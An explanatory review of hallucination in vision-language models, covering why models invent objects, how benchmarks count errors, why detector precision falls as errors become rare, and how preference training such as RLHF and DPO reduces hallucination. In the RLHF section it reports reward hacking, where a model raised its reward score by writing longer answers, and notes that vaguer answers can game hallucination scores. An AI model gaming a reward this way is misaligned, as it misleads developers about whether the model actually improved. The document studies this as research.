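# Hallucination in vision-language models after preference training: rates, remaining errors and detection

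## What do hallucination, preference training and detection mean for a model that reads images?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images and text and answers in text. It can caption a photograph or answer questions about it, and developers have begun to put VLMs into robots, vehicles and medical software. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which is when an answer says something the image does not support, such as mentioning a bench when the picture has none. Since 2023 developers have tried to reduce hallucination with preference training, in which people or other AI models judge which of two answers is better and the VLM learns from those judgements. This training lowers the number of hallucinations but does not remove them all, so it is still useful to have a detector, a method that scores how likely a word, a sentence or a whole answer is to be a hallucination.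 The usual measures make it easy to confuse how far the number of hallucinations falls with how well detectors work after the training.

### From pixels to words

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard design of a VLM, which has a vision encoder, a language model and a smaller network that connects them. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the picture. The connecting network converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the image vectors and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the image, the question and the answer so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

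LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023, is a simple example, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 is the model that hallucination researchers have studied most. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA as an image encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, connected by a single linear layer to the language model Vicuna. LLaVA's instruction data contained about 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images, whereas text-only instruction collections can exceed 100 million examples. The language model's knowledge of which words go together comes overwhelmingly from text.

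### Why a model writes an object that is not there

The preceding text can make a word likely regardless of the image, as "fork" is after "a plate of food with broccoli and a". Researchers call this effect the language prior, and they documented it before VLMs existed. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model a captioning system's errors resembled. For a picture of broccoli, the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's first choice was "fork", and the captioner wrote "fork". When the researchers removed parts from one captioner, the versions that hallucinated more also made errors closer to the language model's. The hallucinated objects tended to come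 late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word sentence.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first generation of VLMs. They used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with exhaustive labels for 80 kinds of object. Developers had built much of the instruction data from this collection. About half of the objects the models invented were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

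Later work has compared the model's output with and without the image. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 yes/no questions about objects and measured how much the image changed the probabilities of the answer. The image made less difference when the model was wrong. The divergence between the distributions with and without the image was 0.46 on questions it got wrong, compared with 1.20 on questions it got right. In their example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but the model writes "seven" whether or not it receives the image.

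They also argue that the encoder is not at fault, because CLIP alone judged the object's presence with 83% accuracy on the questions LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported precision and recall (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions, so always answering "yes" would have done nearly as well. The same figures imply that CLIP was right on only about 15% of the questions about absent objects. The comparison of output distributions better supports the language-prior account, although it also concerns yes/no answers, many of which probably denied objects that were present.

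Studies of the models' internals suggest the same. *FADE* (2026) tracked which components pushed towards the correct answer. The attention layers, which carry information from the image to the words, did so both when the model was correct (+1.2) and when it was wrong (+0.8). The feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22, which process each position separately, pushed towards the correct answer when the model was correct (+8.4) and away from it when the model was wrong (−3.5). The sample held only 50 answers, ten of them wrong. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching, which swaps a component's activity between runs to test whether it matters, and found two pathways involved in hallucination. Their layout was similar in all five VLMs examined.

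The misleading text can also come from the user. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models, for example, to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but increasingly followed the prompt as the number of objects grew. Switching off a small set of attention heads in three VLMs cut these errors by at least 40%.

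Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, replaced a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 13-billion-parameter one and found no consistent effect. The share of invented objects rose slightly in MiniGPT-4, another early VLM, and fell slightly in LLaVA-1.5. They suspected the visual side of the model rather than the language side. But a larger language model does not necessarily have a weaker prior, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Raising the image resolution fourfold should help if poor visual input is the main problem, but it improved LLaVA-1.5's overall score only from 82.9 to 83.5.

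Instruction tuning also encourages hallucination. Sun and colleagues point out that the people who write the training answers do not know what the VLM can make out in the picture. If an answer names a detail too small for the encoder to register, the VLM learns to guess at such details. Preference training is a possible remedy because it compares answers the VLM itself has written, and so can penalise bad guesses.

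### Objects, attributes and relations

A model might describe an image with the sentence "A red kettle stands to the left of the sink." If there is no kettle, the sentence contains an object hallucination. If the kettle is blue, it contains an attribute error, and if the kettle stands to the right, a relation error. Benchmarks classify these errors differently. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, classify a wrong count as an object error, while Wang and colleagues classify it as an attribute error and test only one relation, whether two objects touch. Two published "attribute" rates may therefore cover different errors. Chen and colleagues also put errors of world knowledge, such as mistaking the Louvre's pyramid for an Egyptian one, in a separate category.

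Most research concerns object hallucinations, because they can be checked against a list of what is in the picture. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the hallucinations in the 1,400 human-corrected answers behind one early training method: 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers, 10% attributes and 5% actions. A measure restricted to objects would have missed more than half. GPT-4V, the strongest VLM that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023, also did worse on attributes and relations than on objects. It correctly answered about 90% of questions on absent objects, 80% on attributes and 84% on relations.

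### Training stages and the two meanings of "base model"

A VLM's training has three stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the encoder on images and the language model on text, then join the two using captioned pictures. Some authors use "pretraining" only for the joining step. In the second, instruction tuning, developers train the joined model on questions with example answers, so that it learns to respond in the form a user wants.

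Preference training is the last stage of training, and it uses comparisons between answers. The method is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if people make the comparisons, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if AI models do. In both, the comparisons can be used to train a separate reward model, which then scores the VLM's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the VLM on the compared answers without a reward model. Sun and colleagues, who were the first to apply RLHF to a VLM, collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. They told annotators to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer had any.

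In March 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that training for most leading VLMs stopped after instruction tuning, though they noted that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL had a DPO phase. A year later, Lee (2026) described preference optimization as the standard way to reduce object hallucination in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*.

In most text-only research, "base model" means the pretrained model before any instruction tuning. In most VLM research, it means the model that preference training started from, which has usually been instruction-tuned already. Lee, for example, calls LLaVA-1.5-7B the base model. A text-only study that compares a "base" model with its RLHF version may therefore measure the combined effect of instruction tuning and preference training, while a VLM study that uses the same label measures only the effect of preference training. If instruction tuning did most of the harm to a model's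 confidence scores, the text-only comparison would exaggerate what preference training alone does to a VLM. "Starting model" is a safer name for the checkpoint where preference training begins.

### Four ways to count hallucinations

**CHAIR.** Rohrbach and colleagues devised this measure for captions. It has two forms:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

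One of the paper's examples shows how the scoring works. A captioner described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." A program picks out the words for MSCOCO objects and maps synonyms to a common label, so "woman" becomes "person". This gives person, cell phone and bench, and only the bench is not in the photograph. CHAIRi is therefore 1/3, or 0.33, and CHAIRs is 1/1, because the only caption contains an error. A second system wrote that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored zero on both.

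CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, so a caption could get the colour of the phone wrong, or put it in the wrong hand, without affecting the score. The score also depends on the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", its CHAIRi was 10.5% and its CHAIRs 32.7%; when they asked for "a brief description", the figures were 18.8% and 62.7%. The average caption grew from 64 words to 91, and a longer caption has more chances to include at least one mistake.

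Lee found that 57 to 65% of object mentions in captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and four preference-trained versions repeated a kind of object already named in the same caption. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRi, which counts every mention, was 14.4%, but when Lee counted each object once per caption, 26.4% of the objects were hallucinations. The captions evidently repeat real objects more often than invented ones.

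**AMBER.** Wang and colleagues annotated 1,004 images with 337 kinds of object, four times CHAIR's range, and ask the VLM simply to describe each picture. A program extracts the nouns and keeps those on the benchmark's object list. AMBER computes its own version of CHAIRi for each answer and averages over the answers. Its hallucination rate, Hal, is the share of answers with at least one invented object. A fourth score, Cog, is the share of named objects that come from a list of things people would expect in such a scene but which are absent. The most useful addition is Cover:

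Cover = annotated objects that the answer names ÷ all annotated objects in the image

If annotators had listed five objects in the photograph of the woman, both captions would have a Cover score of 2/5. If the second system had written only "A woman", its hallucination scores would have stayed perfect, but its Cover would have dropped to 1/5. A model can therefore improve its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects, which a measure of coverage would reveal.

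In the 2023 results, GPT-4V did better than CogVLM, an open model, on one measure of hallucination and worse on another. GPT-4V had the lowest share of invented objects of the nine models, 4.6%, but 30.7% of its answers contained at least one. CogVLM had a higher share of invented objects, 5.6%, but only 23.6% of its answers contained any. GPT-4V covered 67% of the objects and CogVLM 57%, so GPT-4V's answers had more chances to include an error. Wang and colleagues also cut answers off at different points and found that Cover and Hal both rise as answers get longer.

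AMBER tests attributes and relations only through separate yes/no questions, so it does not count a wrong colour in a free description. It also does not count invented objects outside its list. Its noun extraction can mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as an invented object.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE, a set of yes/no questions, as a steadier alternative to CHAIR. It asks six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO images, of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three are about objects in the image and three are about absent objects. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways, in order of increasing difficulty: at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image (the "adversarial" version). Early models did badly. The original LLaVA, for example, answered "yes"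 to more than 95% of the questions in every version, so its accuracy was close to 50%.

Scores have barely changed in recent models, partly because the answer key contains errors. *SHIELD* (2025) reports adversarial accuracy of 85.3%, 85.6% and 86.2% for three successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen VLMs. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. After correction, InternVL2.5-26B, which had the best average score, fell to tenth of seventeen models. Many models also already exceed 90% on both kinds of question, which makes them hard to tell apart.

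POPE also doesn't measure which objects a model mentions without being asked about them. Li and colleagues defend it by comparing models' yes/no answers with their captions. Of 1,445 objects for which MiniGPT-4 answered "no", only five appeared in its captions, and for InstructBLIP, none of 1,303 did. But Sun and colleagues found that yes/no results sometimes disagree with a model's detailed descriptions. Li and colleagues checked only two early models with fairly short captions, so their result is weak evidence that POPE is a good guide to long descriptions from current models.

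**MMHal-Bench.** Sun and colleagues wanted questions closer to real use. They wrote 96 open-ended ones and chose them to make the original LLaVA hallucinate. The questions fall into eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and false premises. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 without the image, by comparing the answer with a list of the objects in the picture and an answer written by a person.

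This benchmark covers a wider range of errors than the other three, but its grading is less reliable. In the original study, GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. However, *RLHF-V* (2023) concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from such incomplete descriptions, and in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) a manual check of wins and losses disagreed with the score about 20% of the time, in both directions. OpenAI has since deprecated the GPT-4 version that did the original grading, so *SHIELD* had to rescore its starting model with a newer one, and scores from different years are not strictly comparable. The original study also acknowledges that the benchmark can reward short or evasive answers. With only 96 questions, sampling error alone is about 10 percentage points either way if half the answers contain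 hallucinations.

### Why a good detector looks worse when errors are rare

The benchmarks above score a model over many answers, but a detector judges one item at a time, so researchers need to know whether each item is hallucinated to grade it. *MetaToken* (2024) uses CHAIR to label every object in a caption as real or hallucinated and tests a detector against those labels. The labels share CHAIR's limits, so if a detector flags a real phone because the caption gives it the wrong colour, the flag counts as a false alarm.

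A detector gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold that the user sets. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of hallucinations that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinations. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct items.

Two metrics summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of hallucinations in the data.

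That last property makes AUPRC and precision depend on how often the model errs. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes that CHAIRi can be read as the probability that an object the model names is a hallucination. Lee measured it at 14.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3.4% for RLAIF-V, a version of that model with preference training on AI feedback. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of correct mentions in both models, two rates invented for illustration. Over 10,000 object mentions, it would produce the following.

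| | Starting model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated mentions | 1,440 | 340 |
| Correct mentions | 8,560 | 9,660 |
| Hallucinations flagged (80%) | 1,152 | 272 |
| Correct mentions flagged (10%) | 856 | 966 |
| Precision | 57% | 22% |
| Hallucinations missed | 288 | 68 |

Precision drops from 57% to 22% although the detector is exactly as good as before. In general, with a true positive rate *t*, a false positive rate *f* and an error rate *e*,

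precision = *t·e* ÷ (*t·e* + *f*·(1 − *e*))

and a smaller *e* shrinks the numerator while the false alarms stay. To get back to 57% at the lower error rate, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 2%. A person who checks every flag would find most of them groundless and might reasonably stop checking. Yet the same person would also face fewer undetected errors, 68 where there had been 288.

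AUROC does not change in this example, because it compares hallucinations with correct items regardless of how many there are of each. AUPRC can mislead unless the error rate is reported with it. An AUPRC of 40% is under three times the level expected from guessing for the starting model, but nearly twelve times that level for the trained one.

The example assumes that the remaining errors are a fair sample of the original ones, which may not be true. If preference training removed 1,100 of the 1,440 hallucinations, all from the 1,152 that the detector could catch, the detector would catch 52 of the remaining 340, or 15%. If training instead removed the 288 that the detector missed and 812 of the others, the detector would catch all 340 that remained. The detector and the fall in the error rate are the same in both cases, but the remaining errors differ in how hard they are to detect, which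 a hallucination rate doesn't measure.

Faulty labels also make up a larger share of recorded errors as the hallucination rate falls. If annotators overlooked objects that account for one in every hundred mentions, those correct mentions would be labeled as hallucinations. They would make up 7% of recorded errors at a hallucination rate of 14.4%, and 29% at a rate of 3.4%. An accurate detector would not flag them, which would lower its score.

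There are therefore three quantities to track through preference training: how many errors the model makes, how hard each one is to spot, and how well a particular detector finds them. The third also depends on the kind of detector. An outside judge, a separate model that compares the text with the image, stays the same when the VLM changes, so if its AUROC falls, the cause is the text it grades or the labels. Preference training does change the VLM's own confidence and internal activations, so the AUROC of a detector that reads those signals can fall even if the remaining errors are no harder for a person to see.

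## How does preference training teach a model to hallucinate less?

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Developers sample answers from the VLM, have people or AI models judge or correct them, form pairs from the results and update the model. Some repeat the cycle with the updated model. The methods differ in who writes the better answer, how the judge finds errors and which formula turns a pair into an update.

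### Training through a reward model

For their RLHF training, Sun and colleagues held back part of LLaVA's instruction data from fine-tuning, had the VLM write new answers to the last question in each conversation, and asked annotators to compare the answers two at a time. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons. This has the same design as the VLM, but it outputs one number for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next word. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

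loss = −log σ(*r*(better answer) − *r*(worse answer))

where *r* is the reward model's score and σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the better answer scores much higher than the worse one.

In the last step, the VLM answered about 72,000 questions and the reward model scored the answers. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm raised the probability of answers that scored well. It also applied a penalty that grew as the VLM's output probabilities moved away from their starting values. Without such a penalty, a model can learn to produce strange text that still scores well.

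Even with the penalty, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, because it had inherited the VLM's weakness at interpreting images. The VLM also learned to raise its score by writing longer answers. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. To address these problems, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model extra text to check answers against, such as the five human-written captions that come with each MSCOCO photograph. They also added penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

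Ordinary RLHF left the model's MMHal-Bench score at 1.8 out of 6, the same as before preference training, while its score on a general helpfulness test rose from 86.3 to 93.4. So people's comparisons alone made the answers more pleasing but no more accurate on MMHal-Bench. The version with captions and penalties scored 2.1 and 94.1 on the same two tests. The penalties, rather than the captions, could account for some of the MMHal-Bench gain, and a difference of 0.3 points on 96 questions could easily be due to chance.

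Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler use of the reward model. They used it to filter out between 30% and 70% of the instruction data and fine-tuned a VLM on the rest, but the MMHal-Bench score hardly changed. They suggest that a model has to receive negative feedback on its own bad answers to learn what to avoid, although a weak reward model would also explain the result.

### Direct preference optimization

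Most later methods use DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It has the same goal as the PPO step, a high reward without moving far from the starting model. For the model that best meets this goal, the reward of an answer *y* has a known form:

*r*(*y*) = β · log[π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)] + β · log *Z*

*Z* depends on the image and the question but not on the answer, so it cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. Putting this reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

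loss = −log σ(β · log[π(*y*⁺) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺)] − β · log[π(*y*⁻) ÷ π₀(*y*⁻)])

- *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one.
- π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, given the image and the question. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- π₀(*y*) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model.
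- β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Many VLM studies use 0.1, and *RLHF-V* used 0.5.

Suppose a photograph shows a blue kettle beside a sink. The preferred answer is "A blue kettle stands to the left of the sink", and the rejected answer replaces "blue" with "red". After "A", the starting model gives "blue" a probability of 0.3 and "red" 0.6. For simplicity, assume training doesn't change the other words' probabilities, so only the colour affects the loss.

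At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The model favours the wrong colour two to one, but this doesn't affect the loss, which measures only changes from the reference.

Now suppose training swaps the two probabilities. The ratio for "blue" is then 2 and the ratio for "red" is 0.5, with logarithms of 0.693 and −0.693. The difference is 1.386, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.139. Since σ(0.139) is 0.535, the loss falls to 0.626. With β = 0.5, the same swap would lower the loss to 0.405, leaving much less to gain from moving the probabilities further.

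The loss can also fall in an undesirable way. If "blue" drops to 0.15 and "red" to 0.05, the loss is 0.608, which is lower than after the swap, even though the correct answer is now half as likely as at the start. The lost probability has gone to other words, which may be wrong too. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, observed such falls in the probability of preferred answers during VLM training. They added a second term, called an anchor, which penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference:

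anchor = −log σ(β · log[π(*y*⁺) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺)])

| | "blue" | "red" | DPO loss | Anchor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Probabilities swap | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.626 | 0.659 | 1.285 |
| Both fall | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.608 | 0.728 | 1.336 |

With the anchor, the swap has the lower total.

After training, the log ratio in the DPO loss can also serve as a reward for new answers. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest log ratio. The chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than usual until the researchers divided the log ratio by the answer's length.

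### Where the preferences come from

Two long answers are hard to rank when each is right about some details and wrong about others. *RLHF-V* instead had annotators correct the wrong passages in an answer, 2.65 on average, and paired the corrected version with the original for preference training. The words before the first correction are the same in both versions, so they cancel in the ordinary DPO loss. The method also counts each corrected token five times as much as an unchanged one. In a ten-token sentence with one correction, the corrected token carries 36% of the weight rather than 10%.

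The extra weight made little difference. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.5% of the final model's answers and in 57.5% with plain DPO, a gap of about three answers in a test of 146. Further instruction tuning on human-labelled questions about images had a larger effect. Without any preference training, it reduced the rate from the starting model's 74.7% to 65.1%, half of the total fall. Still, 200 corrections did about as well as some 2,000 of Sun and colleagues' comparisons.

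Yu and colleagues replaced the annotators with another VLM. The model being trained answers each question several times with different random seeds. A language model splits the answers into separate claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and turns each into a yes/no question. The judging VLM answers these questions, and an answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely than "yes". Any two answers to the same question can form a pair if their scores differ, but each question gives at most two pairs. After training on these pairs, the updated model writes new answers for the next round, for four rounds in total.

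Splitting the answers into claims made the judge far more reliable. People agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, but with only 66.7% of the pairs made by having the same judge grade whole answers. Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of MSCOCO photographs. The starting model's descriptions included an invented object 54.5% of the time. Training on whole-answer grades reduced that rate only to 53.1%, while training on the split claims reduced it to 20.6%.

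The score gives no credit for correct claims, so a vague answer can beat an informative one that contains a single error. Yu and colleagues discarded pairs with very short preferred answers until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differed by less than a word, but the preferred answers may still name fewer objects.

HSA-DPO uses a trained model to detect hallucinations. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4V label sentences from VLM answers with the type of hallucination, the reason for the label and a severity from 1 to 3. They trained an open VLM on these labels, used it to flag errors in further answers, and had LLaVA-1.5 rewrite the flagged answers. They estimate that 16,000 preference pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $4,800 for human annotation.

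The detector was essential to this method. When LLaVA-1.5 rewrote the answers without being told where the errors were, the trained model invented objects in 42.1% of Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 5.3% for the full method. But the detector also limits what the model can learn, because any error it misses stays in the rewritten answer, and training rewards that error along with the rest of the answer.

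Xiao and colleagues also multiply the rejected answer's log ratio by the average severity of its sentences, so that training penalizes serious errors more. Without this weighting, the rate was 6.7% instead of 5.3%. But the average can be low for a long answer even if it contains a serious error. One major error, scored 3, in six sentences gives an average severity of 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, so the rejected answer's log ratio gets half the weight it would have in plain DPO.

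Other methods get their preferences at lower cost. CHAIR-DPO uses the CHAIR score as the reward, so the reward covers only the benchmark's 80 kinds of object. In CSR, or calibrated self-rewarding, the VLM scores its own candidate answers. HA-DPO, an early method, has GPT-4 find and correct errors in the VLM's answers.

Other methods, such as POVID and HALVA, start from a correct answer and insert errors into it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, object that the inserted errors are not the ones the VLM makes. Training then lowers the probability of mistakes that were already unlikely and may not reduce the ones the model does make.

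Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, try to make the inserted errors more natural. They remove the words for objects, attributes and relations from a good answer, then have a VLM fill the gaps using a different but similar photograph, which produces a fluent description with plausible mistakes. The benefit was small on POPE's adversarial questions, where LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85.10 before this training, 85.16 after it and 85.06 with POVID.

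### Learning from answers the model would not write

Researchers call an answer on-policy if the model in training is reasonably likely to produce it, and off-policy otherwise. PPO always trains the model on its own current answers. DPO can use answers from any source, and a correction by a person or a stronger model may contain words that the VLM would hardly ever produce.

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot learn such corrections. DPO penalizes the new model for moving away from the reference model, and the penalty becomes infinite if the new model gives any probability to an answer that had none under the reference. A language model gives every sequence of words at least a tiny probability, so the penalty is never actually infinite. Their argument about the size of the updates is more useful. Each update is proportional to σ(*r*(*y*⁻) − *r*(*y*⁺)), which is 0.5 at first and shrinks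 as the preferred answer's reward rises. The reward of an initially unlikely answer can rise a long way while the answer remains unlikely, so the updates can become small before the model learns to give it.

Suppose a stronger model corrected the description of the kettle and wrote "cobalt", a word the VLM gives a probability of 0.0001. Raising this to 0.01 adds 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, to the reward, while doubling the probability of "blue" adds only 0.07. In a correction with ten words like "cobalt", the reward would rise by 4.6. If the rejected answer's reward stayed the same, the updates would shrink to 2% of their original size, even though the VLM would still choose each of those words only 1% of the time.

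To test this, Yang and colleagues measured the probability of 200 heavily revised answers from GPT-4V. Plain DPO hardly changed it. In their own method, OPA-DPO, GPT-4V first corrects the VLM's answers with as few changes as possible. The VLM then undergoes ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections and on a set of good reference answers, which makes them likely. The fine-tuned model serves as both the starting point and the reference for DPO. Unlike RLAIF-V, which takes its data from the model, OPA-DPO thus brings the model closer to the data. The table gives the percentage of AMBER descriptions with an invented object for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

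| | Starting model | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 34.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 11.6 |
| 13 billion parameters | 31.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 12.8 |

Fine-tuning followed by DPO worked best at both model sizes, but only the larger model's results clearly support the theory. In the larger model, DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 4.3 points without fine-tuning and by 8.6 points after it. In the smaller model, the reductions were 12.1 and 11.6 points, so the benefits of the two stages roughly added up, as they might if the stages worked independently.

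A test by Yu and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the source of the answers matters. They built pairs from the VLM's own answers to the questions in the RLHF-V dataset, then replaced the preferred answers with that dataset's human-corrected ones. The human answers were more accurate, but after training on them the VLM invented an object in 25.7% of Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 10.1% after training on only its own answers. This could be because the VLM gave the human answers a low probability, or because their style was different. If every preferred answer comes from one source and every rejected answer from another, a model can tell them apart by their wording without learning which objects are real. Yu and colleagues favour the style explanation.

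Their other results show that the pairs do not have to come from the model being trained. Pairs that a 12-billion-parameter VLM wrote and judged also reduced hallucination in four other VLMs, in some cases more than in the model that wrote them. The preferred and rejected answers in these pairs still share a style, although neither came from the model being trained. The VLMs may also write alike, in which case none of them would assign the answers a very low probability.

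The distinction is also unclear for HSA-DPO. Yang and colleagues class it among the methods with off-policy corrections, but LLaVA-1.5-13B, one of the models that Xiao and colleagues trained, also rewrote the answers, so the corrections were probably close to what that model could have written unaided. HSA-DPO's AMBER rate of 13.4% is close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%.

Later methods have kept the pairs close to the model's own text. Peng (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence Level Early Intervention*, describes SENTINEL, which builds pairs of single sentences at the point in a description where hallucination first appears. It does this over several rounds, and the preferred sentence has to fit the text before it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, argue that existing pairs are still off-policy, meaning that they don't come from the model being trained, and that many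 don't depend on the image.

### Learning from the text alone

The image is an input to every probability in the DPO loss, but nothing in the loss forces the model to use it. If most corrections in the data changed "red" to "blue", the model could reduce its loss by writing "blue" more often, whatever the image shows. It could also learn to avoid objects that annotators often deleted. Either habit might lower a hallucination rate, but the model would be no better at recognizing what is in the image.

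To test whether DPO makes use of the images, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions had similar MMHal-Bench scores, and the one trained without images did slightly better. They concluded that the model had learned preferences from DPO that ignore the image.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because DPO with images had very little effect in this experiment. It raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28 and reduced the share of answers with hallucinations from 58% to 56%, on only 96 questions. Two kinds of training that barely change a model will produce similar scores whatever they teach. The same comparison would be more informative for a method such as RLAIF-V, which has a large effect.

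Their remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

image loss = −log σ(β · log[π(*y*⁺ | *m*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺ | *m*)] − β · log[π(*y*⁺ | *m*′) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺ | *m*′)])

Here *m* is the original image, *m*′ is a damaged version, and the bar means "given". The preferred answer has to gain more probability with the original image than with the damaged one, so making the word "blue" more likely regardless of the image no longer helps. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image loss and the anchor.

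Removing one part of mDPO at a time shows that the image loss matters most. With all three parts, 27.0% of Bunny's Object HalBench descriptions included objects that weren't in the image, compared with 34.3% without the anchor, 40.3% without the image loss and 44.3% with DPO alone. About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions with false premises, where mDPO scored 4.17 on average and DPO scored 1.50. This suggests that mDPO improves the model's use of the image. But there were only 12 such questions, and a model that had just learned to challenge premises more often would also score higher on them.

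The damaged image must be neither too different from the original nor too similar. Wang and colleagues got their best result from randomly cropped images. When they used an unrelated photograph, the rate was 40.7%, no better than without the image loss, presumably because the model can easily recognise such a mismatch without attending to details. *RLHF-V* had identified cropping as a cause of hallucination, since it can remove an object that the training answer still mentions. mDPO uses the same mismatch by treating the cropped image as the wrong one.

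Other researchers have looked for more demanding contrasts. Xing and colleagues use the similar photograph from which they generated the rejected answer as the contrasting image. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, synthesise images that lead VLMs to name objects that are typical of the scene but absent from it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, say that many image-pair methods still lack fine-grained visual contrast. EMPO instead gives extra weight to the words that name entities.

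Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) also raise a mathematical objection in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. In ordinary DPO, the term *Z* cancels because both answers belong to the same image and question. In an image pair, each image has its own *Z*, and the two do not cancel. The image loss therefore leaves out part of the difference in reward, so the theory behind DPO no longer guarantees that it leads to the intended model. It may still work in practice, as the mDPO results suggest.

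OPA-DPO also has an image loss, which uses a damaged picture with 30% of its pixels masked. Without this loss, the 7-billion-parameter model's AMBER rate rose from 11.6% to 15.4%, and the share of answers that got stuck repeating a sentence or phrase rose from 0.6% to 15.7%. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from preventing repetition, which need not involve the image.

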